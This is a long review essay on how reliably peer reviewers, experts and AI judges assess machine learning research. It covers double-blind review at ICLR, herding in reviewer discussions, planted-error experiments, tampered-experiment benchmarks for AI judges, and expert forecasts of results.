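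ICLR switched from single-blind to double-blind review in 2018. In *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021) found no significant change in the overall relationship between authors' prestige and scores after the switch. But when they divided each year's papers into thirds by the authors' citations, scores for the most prestigious third were lower in 2018 than in 2017, while scores for the other two thirds did not change significantly. Acceptance rates did not change significantly, probably because many of the prestigious authors' papers were good enough to be accepted anyway.

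This is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. Other things may have changed at the conference between 2017 and 2018, and the researchers analyzed the data by thirds only after the simpler test found nothing. A comparison of 2018 with 2019, both double-blind years, showed no similar drop, which is somewhat reassuring.

Reviewers also disagreed more after ICLR hid authors' names. Sun and colleagues had expected this, because a famous name gives all of a paper's reviewers the same reason to raise their scores. If they are right, reviewers agreed more in 2017, when they could see the names, partly because they shared this bias.

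To see whether decisions improved, Sun and colleagues compared citations of rejected papers over two years. Papers rejected in 2018 received fewer citations than papers rejected in 2017, which suggests that reviewers had become better at spotting weak work. But the switch also increased the share of papers that first appeared online after the decision, from 12 percent in 2017 to 55 percent in 2018. Late posting may itself have reduced how many people read the rejected papers. Sun and colleagues add that blind reviewers might be harsher on novel work, which tends to gather citations slowly.

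### Borderline papers at ICLR

Double-blind review at ICLR does not hide authors completely, because they may post a preprint, a public version of the paper with their names on it, before the decision. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examines whether area chairs still favor authors from prestigious institutions. It starts with 31,711 submissions from 2019 to 2025 and keeps the 10,416 with average scores closest to the point where half of papers are accepted. These scores leave the most room for the area chair's judgment.

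They first compared papers with equal scores and found that area chairs accepted them less often if none of the authors came from a top-25 computer science institution. They had divided the data into two parts, and the gap was 0.5 percentage points in one and 1.6 in the other. The scores hardly differed by prestige, so the gap seems to come from the area chairs' decisions and not from the reviews. Papers from outside Western, rich, democratic countries were at no disadvantage, and the results for gender went in opposite directions in the two parts.

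A gap this small could easily be chance. When Ibrahim and colleagues randomly shuffled the prestige labels within each year, they got gaps at least as large 67 percent of the time in one part and 20 percent in the other. The ICLR 2026 papers, which they collected only after settling on their method, provide better evidence. The gap there was 2.8 points, and random shuffling produced one as large only 3.3 percent of the time.

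Even a prestige gap of 2.8 percentage points in acceptance is small compared with the noise in reviewing. Across the borderline group, acceptance rises from about 12 to 86 percent as the average score rises by one standard deviation, so a difference of 0.04 standard deviations in a paper's average score would have the same effect as the prestige gap. The individual noise in one reviewer's score is roughly twenty times that difference.

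The gap was much larger when a preprint made the authors identifiable before the decision. Among these papers, those from less prestigious institutions were 3.4 points less likely to be accepted at equal scores. Among the rest, the difference was 0.2 points. This is what one would expect if some area chairs recognized the authors and favored prestigious institutions. But authors choose whether to post a preprint, and groups at top institutions may choose differently from others. It is also unknown which area chairs saw which preprints, and this comparison was not one of the researchers' main preregistered tests.

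A gap at equal scores may have an innocent explanation, as may the differences between topics that Xu and colleagues found, because area chairs can notice strengths that the scores miss. Topic could also contribute to the gap, since Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for field but differences between topics within a field could remain.

To separate bias from better information, Ibrahim and colleagues used an outcome test, which compares how papers fare after the decision. If area chairs demand more from authors at less prestigious institutions, those authors' accepted papers should turn out better than other accepted papers with the same scores. Their rejected papers should also turn out better than other rejected papers with the same scores, because some of them would have passed a fair standard. Researchers who use this test to study police searches can't see what unsearched drivers were carrying,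 but ICLR's rejected papers are public, so Ibrahim and colleagues could test both acceptances and rejections.

An outcome test can mislead when one group has more papers far above the standard, because those papers raise the group's average whatever standard the reviewers applied. This is another reason to look only at borderline papers. As a further safeguard, the researchers would conclude there was discrimination only if a group had both lower acceptance at equal scores and better outcomes afterward.

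They measured citations, two kinds of novelty, how far a paper displaced earlier work and, for rejected papers, where they were eventually published. None of the 27 tests across prestige, country and gender found a group with both lower acceptance and better outcomes. In fact, borderline papers from less prestigious institutions later received slightly fewer citations than other papers with the same scores, whether ICLR had accepted or rejected them.

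This null result does not show that area chairs treated everyone equally. Citations depend partly on fame. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for how much the authors' earlier work had been cited, but authors at well-known institutions may get noticed more for other reasons. If so, papers from less prestigious institutions could be better than their citations suggest. The researchers also could not trace about 30 percent of the rejected papers. Under extreme assumptions about the missing ones, rejected papers from less prestigious institutions could have done considerably worse or better than the others.

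A more basic problem is that an area chair can use prestige in a way that an outcome test cannot detect. Suppose papers from top institutions have an average quality of 7 out of 10, other papers average 5, and an area chair accepts any paper with an expected quality of at least 6. Because the chair is unsure how to judge the evidence in a paper, they give equal weight to that evidence and to the institution's average. A paper from a top institution then needs a score of only 5 on its own evidence, while a paper from elsewhere needs a 7. Both papers have an expected quality of 6, so if the averages are right, they will do equally well afterward and the test will not detect the different treatment.

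Such a chair makes smaller errors on average than one who ignores institutions, but still systematically underrates excellent papers from obscure places and overrates poor ones from famous places. A second chair who relies on the same averages would make the same mistakes. Double-blind review is supposed to prevent such decisions even when the averages are accurate.

### Who speaks first in the discussion

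Reviewers may also tend to follow whoever speaks first, which could turn one person's error into the whole panel's. The 2020 herding trial tested this on 1,544 ICML papers, chosen because they looked borderline and their reviewers disagreed. For 755 papers, the organizers asked the most positive reviewer to start the discussion and later asked the most negative one to join. For the other 789, they did the reverse. The reviewers did not know about the experiment.

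Many reviewers did as the organizers asked, so the people who started the discussions had given an average initial score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on a six-point scale. Herding would have led to more acceptances in the first group, but its acceptance rate was 21 percent, compared with 25 percent in the second. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.122), and its 95 percent interval runs from 8 percentage points fewer acceptances to 1 point more, so any increase from herding on the first speaker is probably small. Average scores rose by 0.01 points in both groups, compared with a spread of about 1.1 points between reviewers of the same paper.

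Stelmakh and colleagues found that reviewers moved toward the panel's average instead. Those who started the discussion moved too, and the spread of scores fell by about 0.2 points. Discussion therefore made the panel agree more without changing its average opinion. The researchers cite a similar result from medicine, where pairs of reviewers who discussed the quality of patients' care agreed more with each other afterward, but no more with other pairs. At NeurIPS 2021, too, discussion barely changed the correlation between committees.

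The trial can't rule out every kind of influence. The reviewers had already written their own reviews and could read the others' before the discussion began, which probably made them harder to sway. The organizers chose which reviewers to ask to lead the discussion, so the result may not apply when a forceful or eminent reviewer decides to lead it.

### Favoring an author and believing a claim

Most of these studies measured overall scores, which cover more than soundness. A reviewer who recognizes a famous name may consider a result more important without being any more likely to believe it. The resubmission trial found lower scores for quality, which includes soundness, so its result comes closer to measuring judgments of truth. Even there, the researchers had no correct score for comparison, so they can't say which group of reviewers was closer to the truth.

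*Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that had a different purpose and changed the evidence itself. The experimenters wrote a fake paper and recruited 108 researchers who had, or were working toward, a PhD. An animated graph showed the paper's main result, that the proposed method raised a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. Half of the participants saw a frozen frame in which the rating reached only 2.23. After these participants submitted their scores, the experimenters told them that the graph had frozen because of a technical error, showed them the full version and let them revise their scores.

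The participants did respond to the evidence. Those who saw the full graph from the start rated the paper's evaluation higher than those who saw the frozen frame. After the second group revised their scores, the two groups' scores no longer differed significantly, so the trial found no sign that people had clung to their first impressions. The trial had only 108 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

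A one-line checklist note that a paper had been rejected before seems to have moved overall scores about as much as hiding nearly all of a method's measured benefit. A reviewer who saw the full result gave a higher overall score than one who saw the frozen frame 59 percent of the time, counting ties as half. In the resubmission trial, a reviewer who did not see the rejection note gave a higher overall score than one who did 58 percent of the time. The two comparisons involved different people and papers, and both figures are uncertain.

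Neither trial tested whether reviewers are biased against claims they already disbelieve. *Prior and Prejudice*, by Stelmakh and colleagues, describes an older experiment outside machine learning that did. In 1977 Mahoney sent reviewers manuscripts with identical methods but different results. Reviewers were significantly harsher when the results contradicted their theoretical views. If most of a field held the same view, most of its reviewers would make this mistake about the same papers, and hiding the authors' names would not prevent it.

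## Whether reviewers notice planted errors

Researchers can test whether reviewers miss flaws by putting a known flaw into a paper, sending it out for review and counting how many reviewers report the flaw. In experiments at medical journals, reviewers reported roughly a third or fewer of the major errors. Very few comparable experiments have tested reviewers of machine learning papers, and most recent planted-error studies in machine learning test AI systems instead of human reviewers.

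A planted error provides the ground truth that most of the bias experiments lacked. But experimenters can only plant flaws they know about, so they won't plant a mistake that their whole field makes without realizing it.

### Medical reviewers

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) describe the largest of these experiments in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. They sent the same three papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each paper. Reviewers reported an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

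Two older experiments had similar results. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues sent an invented drug trial to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The 203 who replied found about a third of its ten major errors. In the same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn altered a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted, and the 221 reviewers who replied commented on an average of two of its eight weaknesses.

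Reviewers may notice more errors than they report. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor at Oxford, describes reviewing a *BMJ* paper, probably the one from 1998, without knowing that eight errors had been planted in it. Greenhalgh told the editors that the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to supply more, but they never asked for them. Greenhalgh suspects that many other reviewers did the same.

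This probably explains some of the low counts, but not most of them. If reviewers had mainly stopped early because the paper was hopeless, those who recommended rejection should have listed fewer errors than the rest, but Schroter and colleagues found that they listed more. The most frequently reported error in all three papers was biased randomization, a flawed way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with less than 40 percent of the others, who had no reason to leave out such a serious flaw.

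Training helped only a little. In an earlier report on the same trial, Schroter, Black and colleagues found that trained reviewers reported about three major errors in the second paper, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers, but the advantage had disappeared six months later. Cochrane's review of ten studies on training peer reviewers concludes that training may slightly improve error detection.

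Some misses also reflect a bias toward positive results. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from the European Association of Science Editors, summarizes an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopedics journals read one of two versions of a clinical trial that differed only in whether the treatment worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no effect and gave the same methods higher scores in the other version. If machine learning reviewers behave the same way, they will check a paper less carefully when it reports that its new method beats existing ones, as nearly every paper that proposes a method does.

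Ordinary reviewers also seem to be poor at noticing what a paper leaves out. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* examines omissions that nobody planted, checking 119 manuscripts against nine reporting requirements, such as explaining how patients were randomized. Two specialists judged the reporting inadequate on 421 of the 1,071 items. The usual peer reviewers flagged 19 percent of those items and 20 percent of the adequate ones, so an editor could not tell from a complaint whether information was missing. Early-career researchers with an online checklist tool flagged 84 percent of the inadequate items and 37 percent of the adequate ones. In this case, the checklist helped far more than adding ordinary reviewers would have.

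### Telling shared misses from random ones

An average detection rate doesn't reveal whether reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose that ten reviewers all read a set of papers containing 100 planted errors. In one field, each reviewer has a 0.3 chance of finding any given error. In another, half of the errors are invisible to everyone, and each reviewer has a 0.6 chance of finding any of the rest. The average reviewer finds 30 errors in both fields, but the number of reviewers who find each error is very different:

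| Reviewers who find the error | Errors, if all are equally hard | Errors, if half are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 50.0 |
| 1–2 | 35.5 | 0.6 |
| 3–4 | 46.7 | 7.7 |
| 5–10 | 15.0 | 41.7 |

The middle column is a binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 30 percent of the time. If the number of errors that no reviewer finds is much higher than this distribution predicts, the reviewers have a blind spot.

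More generally, let pᵢ be the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer finds error i, and let p and V be the mean and variance of pᵢ across errors. The number of reviewers out of n who find an error then has variance

np(1−p) + n(n−1)V

The first term is the binomial variance. The second appears only if some errors are harder for every reviewer to notice. The correlation between two reviewers' misses is V/[p(1−p)], which plays the same role as ρ in the formula for averaged ratings. This correlation is 0 in the first field and 0.43 in the second. When the same reviewers read every paper, differences in skill between them can't produce the extra variance and make the variance slightly smaller.

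The distinction between random and systematic error matters even when reviewers miss most errors. An editorial summarized in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions 260 readers who missed 95 percent of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. If they missed them at random, about 13 readers found each discrepancy, and an editor who collected everyone's comments would almost certainly learn of all 39. The editor would learn of only about two if every reader missed the same ones.

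At the *BMJ*, some errors were harder than others for reviewers in general to notice. Schroter and colleagues warn that reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context, while biased randomization was the error caught most often in all three papers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper. With that many reviewers, chance would shift the detection rate for one error by only about two percentage points, so a consistent ranking is good evidence that reviewers find the same errors hard.

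Reviewers also differed from one another. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of errors each reviewer found in the first paper. If all reviewers had the same chance of reporting a given error, and reported each error independently of the others, the standard deviation would be at most 1.36. Some reviewers were evidently more thorough than others, or wrote down more of what they noticed.

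Four independent reviewers would together have left about 26 percent of the major errors in the first *BMJ* paper unreported, even if all the errors had been equally hard to find. Some errors are harder to find than others, which raises that figure because extra reviewers mostly find the easy ones again.

Whether a panel catches an error also depends on how it combines its reviews. In the experiment by Baxt and colleagues, 68 percent of reviewers did not realize that the paper's results did not support its conclusions. If five such reviewers voted on whether the conclusions were sound, the majority would be wrong about 81 percent of the time. But at least one of the five would notice the problem about 85 percent of the time, so an editor who investigated every serious objection would usually catch it. The editor would also have to investigate mistaken objections.

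### Tampered machine learning experiments

Machine learning's closest equivalent to the *BMJ* trial is a small human check of a benchmark made for AI judges. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) started with 981 papers that NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR had chosen for talks or other special attention. Language models wrote up experiments from these papers as research proposals, then made a flawed copy of each by changing one methodological choice. A typical proposal is about 1,050 words long, and a typical edit changes 2 percent of the text. The researchers discarded pairs that were easy for some models, which left 1,858. The judge reads both versions and chooses the sounder one.

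The most common flaw, in 20.5 percent of pairs, is a confounded comparison. It changes a second factor along with the one under study, so nobody can tell which caused the result. Another is an unfair comparison, which includes giving one method more tuning than the other, as in the earlier claim about A and B. Some edits introduce a metric that doesn't fit the claim, or remove the situation where the proposed mechanism would be useful. Others break an assumption of a theorem that the experiment depends on. Only 2.8 percent of pairs involve data leakage, in which a method uses information it shouldn't have, such as the test data, though reviewers have passed many published papers with this flaw.

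Ebadian and colleagues recruited people with graduate-level training in machine learning to check 210 pairs, one person per pair. They first chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original. They then saw the answer and a description of the flaw, and judged whether the flaw was real and serious. They accepted 166 pairs as valid. The sample overrepresented pairs that AI models had gotten wrong. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 86 percent of the whole benchmark is valid.

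Before seeing the answer, the validators chose the original in 123 cases and the tampered version in 73, and marked 14 as unclear. Ebadian and colleagues warn against reading this 59 percent success rate as a measure of human ability. The task was easier than ordinary reviewing because the validators knew that one design contained a flaw and the website highlighted the differences between the two. But the sample favored hard pairs, and 44 of them turned out to have no clear right answer.

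Validators preferred the tampered design in 73 cases. In 46 of these, they agreed that the flaw was real after reading about it. People may be able to recognize flaws that they don't find on their own, but learning the official answer may also have swayed the validators. Only one person judged each pair, so the check can't show whether a second validator would have made the same mistake.

### What AI judges miss

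AI judges do better than chance on these pairs but still make many mistakes. Ebadian and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and gave a model credit only if it chose the original both times, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9 percent. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8 percent of the pairs and scored 79.6 percent on the rest.

Some errors depend only on the order in which a pair is presented. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66 percent of single presentations but got both orders right for only 43 percent of pairs. When models got only one order right, it was often the one that put the original first. Users can detect this kind of error by asking again with the order reversed.

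Other errors belong to the particular pair, and different models share them. Ebadian and colleagues report how many of three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose correctly in both orders. On average, each of the three got 69 percent of the pairs right. If they missed pairs independently and every pair were equally hard, the counts should follow a binomial distribution:

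| Models that were right in both orders | Actual pairs | Expected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290 | 53 |
| 1 | 229 | 362 |
| 2 | 376 | 821 |
| 3 | 963 | 622 |

All three models failed on more than five times as many pairs as expected by chance. Bad questions explain part of this, because validators accepted only 66 percent of the pairs they checked from this group, compared with 93 percent of those that all three models got right. If those rates hold across each group, the benchmark contains about 190 valid pairs that all three models missed, and chance would explain only about 30. The correlation between two models' misses on valid pairs would then be about 0.44. The models came from three different companies, so asking a model from another developer would remove only some of the error.

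There is weak evidence that people and models find the same pairs hard. Validators chose the original in 51 percent of the pairs that all three models missed and 66 percent of the pairs that all three got right. The two groups had 79 and 41 pairs, so the difference could be due to chance, and the first group also contained more bad questions.

Ebadian and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found several patterns behind the wrong choices. Models often mistook detail or disclosure for rigor. One model noticed that the tampered design leaked some supervision through its captions, but chose it because the leak was disclosed, whereas the original left the procedure unspecified. Models also treated common practice as evidence of soundness. One chose a tampered design because it followed the usual approach in its subfield, and criticized the original for being less standard. Models also repeated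 the justifications in the tampered proposal. A judge that reasons in these ways will tend to make the same mistake whenever a flawed method is conventional and well described.

The models often recognized the problem but gave it too little weight. On a set of 896 hard pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when told that one design contained a flaw, and better still when the researchers named the flaw's category. A reviewer of a real paper gets no such hint and has no sound version for comparison. Every model was less accurate, by 4 to 19 percentage points, when it rated each proposal separately. Claude Opus 5 rated the original above the tampered version only 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

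*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* suggests a different weakness, which is failing to notice missing information. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI reviewing systems. The best found 71 errors and the worst 30. Together they found 93, and the other seven were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the information about preregistration (a public record of a study's plan, made in advance) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system flagged either omission.

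Litvak emphasizes how much pooling helped, and the systems did find different errors, but their misses were not independent. If five systems from different developers (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Refine.ink and Reviewer3) had missed errors independently, about two of the 100 errors would have been missed by all five. At least seven were, which would happen by chance about once in 200 times. Running the same general-purpose model three times found no additional errors, so rerunning a model helped much less than using a different one.

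The seven omissions are a small sample, and Litvak had started deleting text because the first set of errors was too easy. Litvak didn't check all 100 errors by hand, so some of the seven may not be real flaws. The study included no human reviewers. The medical manuscripts suggest that people overlook omissions too, but nobody has tested whether they would miss these seven.

Detection rates in such benchmarks depend heavily on the kind of error planted. For *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), language models inserted 713 errors into papers accepted at ICML 2025, each meant to invalidate a central claim. The best of five models, GPT-5, located 39.1 percent of the errors when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper, and 19.2 percent when it could name three. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models, the best system detected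 81.1 percent of 180 errors in machine learning preprints. However, these errors ranged from typos to open contradictions between a paper's abstract and its body, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much AI reviewers improved in a year.

Zubeldia and colleagues also planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers. Most of the systems weren't required to look up citations, and as a result they found at most 27 percent of the errors in which a paper misrepresented work it cited. The one system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers found 47 percent. Reviewers who all lack the same information will miss the same errors, and giving them that information can help more than adding another reviewer. On the machine learning papers, several systems that didn't have to look up citations did about as well as the one that did, perhaps because the models already knew that literature.

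### Errors in published papers

Some studies look for errors that were already in published papers. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and figures that contradict the text. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2 percent of papers. The NeurIPS average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer papers don't fully explain the rise, since mistakes also became more frequent when the checker read only the first ten pages.

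These counts depend on how well the checker works. The researchers examined 316 of its findings and confirmed 263, or 83.2 percent. They also planted 90 errors in papers of their own, and the checker found 60 percent of those. If both rates applied to all 2,500 papers, the true average would be between six and seven mistakes per paper. This estimate is rough because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The 316 findings also came only from papers where the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake, and the checker's own developers judged them.

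Most of the mistakes were minor. The checker flagged a potentially substantive one, such as an invalid proof or a wrong formula in a main result, in 30.8 percent of the NeurIPS papers. Reviewers may not have overlooked every mistake in these accepted papers. A reviewer may have seen a wrong equation number and not mentioned it, and authors may have added mistakes when revising after review. The checker was also instructed not to comment on experimental design, so its count would leave out problems such as a barely tuned baseline.

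## Asking experts to predict results

Researchers can also test judges by asking them to predict the result of an experiment and then running it. Unlike planting an error, this doesn't require the researchers to know the answer in advance. In such studies, experts did no better than chance when choosing between two ideas, and they overestimated AI-generated ideas, their own papers and AI coding tools. But a 2021 forecast of AI progress in mathematics was far too low.

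### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies language models. They read summaries of pairs of methods with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training, and picked the method in each pair that they expected to perform better on more benchmarks. The summaries left out the results. Five researchers judged each of the 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair. The 25 researchers had written 18.6 papers on average, and 68 percent had published on the topic they judged.

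The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9 percent. The standard error is √(0.489 × 0.511 / 45), or about 7.5 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 34 to 64 percent. Five independent experts who were each right 57 percent of the time would have a correct majority 63 percent of the time, which is just inside that interval. The experts may therefore have some skill or be somewhat worse than chance.

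An AI system that Wen and colleagues had trained on the outcomes of older papers got 29 of the same 45 pairs right, seven more than the experts, but the difference could be due to chance. The system got 77 percent right on the full set of 1,585 pairs, so the 45 pairs were probably harder than most.

Wen and colleagues took the correct answers from the papers themselves. They compared two methods only if both appeared in the same paper, and that paper's authors had often invented one of them. If those authors tuned their own method more carefully, an expert who realized that the older method was just as good would have been marked wrong.

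Wen and colleagues also report that individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1 percent of the time. Most of this agreement would occur by chance, because each person's vote helps to decide the majority, so the figure is weak evidence that the experts confidently make the same mistakes. If five people flip coins, they split 3–2 in 20 of the 32 possible cases, 4–1 in ten and 5–0 in two. The majority has 3.4375 members on average, so coin-flippers agree with it 68.75 percent of the time.

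The remaining six points are probably not due to chance, since 45 sets of coin flips would rarely produce so much agreement. Skill alone doesn't explain them either. Independent experts would each need to be right about 71 percent of the time to agree this often, and their majority would then be right on about 85 percent of the pairs. So the experts seem to have shared some opinions that didn't help them identify the better method. But this overlap was small, with an implied correlation of about 0.2 between two experts' choices, close to that between two ICLR reviewers' scores.

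Wen and colleagues' 60 percent ceiling for human performance is less informative. They calculated it from the scores of the best of five experts on each topic, and they used the same pairs to choose that expert. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing at random would average 69 percent.

A more specific sign of shared error is that, according to Wen and colleagues, complexity often misled the experts on pairs where the more mathematically complex method lost. Such a preference could easily go unnoticed in the overall score. If every expert always picked the more complex method and it won half the time, they would agree perfectly and score 50 percent, but they would be wrong about every pair where it lost. Adding more experts would not change this.

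However, choosing pairs by their outcome exaggerates the problem. Complexity may be a useful clue overall, even though anyone who relies on it will do badly on the pairs where it fails. A full test would also need the experts' score on the pairs where the complex method won. Wen and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their AI system, using 289 features of the ideas. The system was right 81.3 percent of the time when the winning method had the feature more strongly and 68.5 percent of the time when it didn't.

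### Predictable and unpredictable results

Some experiments are hard to predict because nobody knows enough. *SciPredict* (2026) tested experts in the natural sciences, who were right about 20 percent of the time. They were right about 80 percent of the time on questions they considered predictable from established principles, and about 5 percent of the time on questions they thought only an experiment could settle. If machine learning researchers can tell this well which results they can predict, an organizer could make a panel more accurate by counting only the predictions its members feel able to make. This wouldn't correct a false belief that the whole field holds confidently, because the organizer would keep the predictions based on it.

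Several 2026 studies test AI models on similar predictions, usually without a human comparison. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five models predict how 269 changes to a working program would affect its score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82 percent of the changes. Its predictions and the actual results shared about half of their variation (R² = 0.49).

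Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, which would be an error the models share. Their evidence is that when they plotted predicted changes against actual ones, the fitted lines had slopes below 1. For Opus 5.5 the slope was 0.61. But a good forecaster with incomplete information should have a slope below 1, because the sensible prediction for an uncertain case lies closer to the average. If P is the best prediction from what the forecaster knows and A is the actual change, then the covariance of P and A equals the variance of P. The slope is then

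Cov(P, A) / Var(A) = Var(P) / Var(A) = R²

An ideal forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would therefore have a slope of 0.49. Opus 5.5's slope was 0.61, so its predictions were too extreme. When it predicted that one change would beat another by a certain amount, the actual difference was on average 0.49/0.61, or 80 percent, of that amount. The same calculation gives 62 to 72 percent for the other four models. The five models therefore share an error, but it is the opposite of the one Bansal and colleagues describe.

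*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts on eight research problems. The experts and models designed experiments, a separate AI system ran them, and the participants used the results to plan their next experiment. Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best expert on each problem to reach the same score, although the 95 percent interval for this advantage is 1.15 to 4.37 times. The strongest human participants were better at interpreting results. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, but these participants began by repeating one to measure how much its result varied, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation.

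Participants in this setup can do well by correcting mistakes quickly as well as by predicting accurately, since anyone who expects the wrong result finds out within hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction alone on 1,173 of the experiments, but only with models. The ground truth from a single run is also somewhat noisy. After repeating 24 experiments nine times each, they found that even a forecaster who knew every experiment's true average would have about a third of the error of someone who always predicted no change.

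Other studies of "research taste" use standards that could hide a shared error. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with what human researchers later published. If a whole field pursued a bad idea, a model that avoided it would lose points. For *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had AI agents propose 415 experiments and forecast their results, but other models judged how the experiments turned out.

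### Ideas before and after someone tried them

In an earlier study, 79 NLP researchers rated ideas for new ways of prompting language models, without knowing which ideas came from other researchers and which from an AI agent. They rated the AI ideas as more novel. To find out whether the ideas worked, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry them out. They randomly assigned each person one idea from a topic the person had chosen. The participants spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers then rated the 24 projects based on AI ideas and the 19 based on human ideas, again without knowing which were which.

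| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Reviewers predicted each idea's effectiveness before the experiments and scored it from the results afterward. The score fell by 1.88 points for AI ideas and 0.05 points for human ideas, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.003 after correction for multiple tests). Noise in individual reviewers' scores can't explain the difference, because there were 24 ideas and several reviewers per idea. The reviewers who made the predictions seem to have systematically overestimated the AI ideas.

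Stricter reviewing by the second group is unlikely to explain why the AI ideas fell more, because it would have lowered the scores of both kinds of ideas, and the effectiveness scores of human ideas hardly changed. Reviewers also rated the two kinds of projects almost equally for code quality and for how closely they followed the original idea. Six AI ideas did lose an attractive feature when participants replaced the planned evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, with automatic ones to save time and money. When Si and colleagues excluded these six, the scores of AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of human ideas.

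Selection could have contributed in two ways. First, if the ideas that people carried out had been the ones with the luckiest early ratings, their scores would have fallen anyway. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the 24 AI ideas averaged 5.78 for novelty, compared with 5.64 for the AI ideas in the earlier study, so this probably didn't matter much. Second, another 23 people started projects and did not finish them, but only one of them stopped because the idea was too vague.

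The other kind of selection took place before any person saw the ideas. The AI agent wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, of which about 200 were distinct, and an automatic ranker picked the best. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that each human researcher contributed only one idea. Picking the most appealing of many ideas favors those that look better than they are. The ranker agreed with human reviewers only 53.3 percent of the time, little better than guessing, but the reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1 percent of the time, so the ranker may have picked up a good part of what reviewers find appealing. If it did, the reviewers' error is still real, and selection helps to explain why it affected AI ideas more than human ones.

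The samples are too small to show which ideas turned out better. After the experiments, human ideas scored 0.66 points higher for effectiveness, but a gap of that size between groups of 19 and 24 projects could easily be chance.

Small samples also make it hard to say whether reviewers could pick out the best ideas within each group. The correlation between effectiveness scores before and after was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. For human ideas, the reviewers' predictions were right on average but had almost no relation to which ideas worked. But the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5 in either group, since noise in both sets of ratings would lower the measured one. The study can't show how much of the failure to predict which ideas worked was common to the reviewers.

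*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), a study with many more participants, suggests one source of shared error. Scientists rated AI ideas that resembled their own work as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. They may know more about such ideas. If the preference is instead a bias, a panel from one subfield would share it, while in a mixed panel it would differ from person to person.

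### Authors' forecasts for their own papers

Shortly after the submission deadline for NeurIPS 2021, the organizers asked authors how likely their papers were to be accepted, and told them in the question that the conference had recently accepted about 21 percent of submissions. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) analyzed 9,907 answers in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*. The median forecast was 70 percent, but the conference accepted 27 percent of these papers.

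Some optimism is reasonable for an author who knows the paper is good, but the consistency experiment at the same conference suggests that it should be limited. A paper accepted by one committee had only about a 49 percent chance of being accepted by the other. The typical author gave their own paper a higher chance than that, which would have been overconfident even if another committee had already accepted it.

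Forecasts up to 35 percent matched the acceptance rate well. Above 35 percent, papers with higher forecasts were not more likely to be accepted. Rastogi and colleagues measured the total error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection). Male authors, the largest group, scored 0.40. Area chairs and senior area chairs did a little better on their own papers, at 0.33. Forecasting 27 percent for every paper would have scored about 0.20.

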